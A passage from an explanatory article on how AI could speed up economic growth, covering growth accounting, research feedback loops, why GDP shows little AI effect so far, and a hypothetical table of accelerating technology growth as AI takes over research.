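| 10 times as fast | 1.8 points | 7.2 points |

On the lower estimate, even a tenfold speed-up would not quite double the growth of output per hour. The right figure probably lies between the two columns, because new technology comes from more than private research. Governments and universities also pay for research, American firms use foreign discoveries, and many companies improve their methods without reporting any research. But some of those improvements happen in shops and on factory floors, where faster laboratories would help less.

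Growth accounting also credits new machines to capital even when people bought them because technology had improved. With a capital share of 40 percent, total factor productivity growth of 0.8 percent a year eventually raises output per worker by 0.8/0.6 = 1.3 percent a year. That is about two thirds of the 1.9 percent, so technology matters more for long-run growth than growth accounting suggests.

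Another objection is that past research mostly didn't produce more researchers. Better kitchen appliances may have saved people time, but they did little to speed up later research. If AI did the research, better chips and software would speed it up, so the average value of research since 1988 is a poor guide to this feedback loop. However, the loop is as strong as Davidson and colleagues find only if better AI can also do useful work outside AI research, so their result still depends on broad automation.

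Others doubt that broad automation has to be slow. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* accepts that multiplying the world's physical capital tenfold in ten years, which would require growth of 26 percent a year, would be far too expensive with today's technology. But it questions the assumption that there is a limit to how fast physical investment can proceed. Cheaper ways of building factories and power plants would have to come from research. So even if automated factories produced most of the additional output, as Erdil and Barnett expect, research could still determine how soon those factories appeared.

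### What GDP shows so far

Korinek told Cole that AI had not yet visibly affected growth, productivity or unemployment, although investment in it had grown 2.5-fold a year for two years. Korinek explained that companies are still working out how best to use AI, and that productivity is hard to measure in cognitive work.

Investment in AI can itself raise GDP, but the part spent on imports doesn't add to it. If a company spends $100 million on a data center, including $70 million on foreign equipment, GDP rises directly by only $30 million. That rise wouldn't show that AI is useful, because a data center counts toward GDP when it is built, even if it never earns a profit. Higher productivity is the relevant evidence for the growth models.

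The lack of a visible effect fits the modest scenario, but it doesn't rule out the others, because AI has nearly the same effect in mid-2026 in all three Anthropic scenarios. They diverge mostly after 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should show how quickly AI improves and spreads, though other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

### Why research could speed up growth with little warning

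An acceleration that began in research would be especially hard to see in advance. Suppose AI now does as much research as 1 percent of all human researchers, and that this amount triples each year relative to human research. Suppose also that AI can replace researchers completely, so that its effort simply adds to theirs. The equation from the Anthropic scenarios then gives the following path:

| Year | AI's share of research effort | Growth of technology |
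|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 8% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 21% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 45% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 71% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 88% | 10.6% |

After three years, technology is growing only 0.4 percentage points faster than at the start, a change that could easily be mistaken for ordinary economic fluctuations. Over the next three years, its growth rate rises fivefold. If research had bottlenecks that only people could clear, the rise would be slower and would level off sooner, but the first few years would look much the same.

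GDP would respond later still, because firms have to turn discoveries into products and customers have to adopt them. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the US economy's main source of horsepower until 1920. With a delay of only three years, GDP in the last row of the table would reflect technology growth of 2.1 percent, while technology in laboratories was already growing at 10.6 percent. A longer delay would also make the eventual boom more gradual, which is one reason Moll and Imas can expect an explosion in AI's abilities without double-digit growth.

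Official statistics could even show a decline in research at first. National accounts generally value the research a company does for its own use at cost. If AI did $100 million worth of a laboratory's work for $20 million, and the laboratory kept the savings, measured investment in research would fall by $80 million even though the discoveries were the same. GDP would show the benefit only once those discoveries led to better or cheaper products, and only if statisticians measured the improvement in quality.
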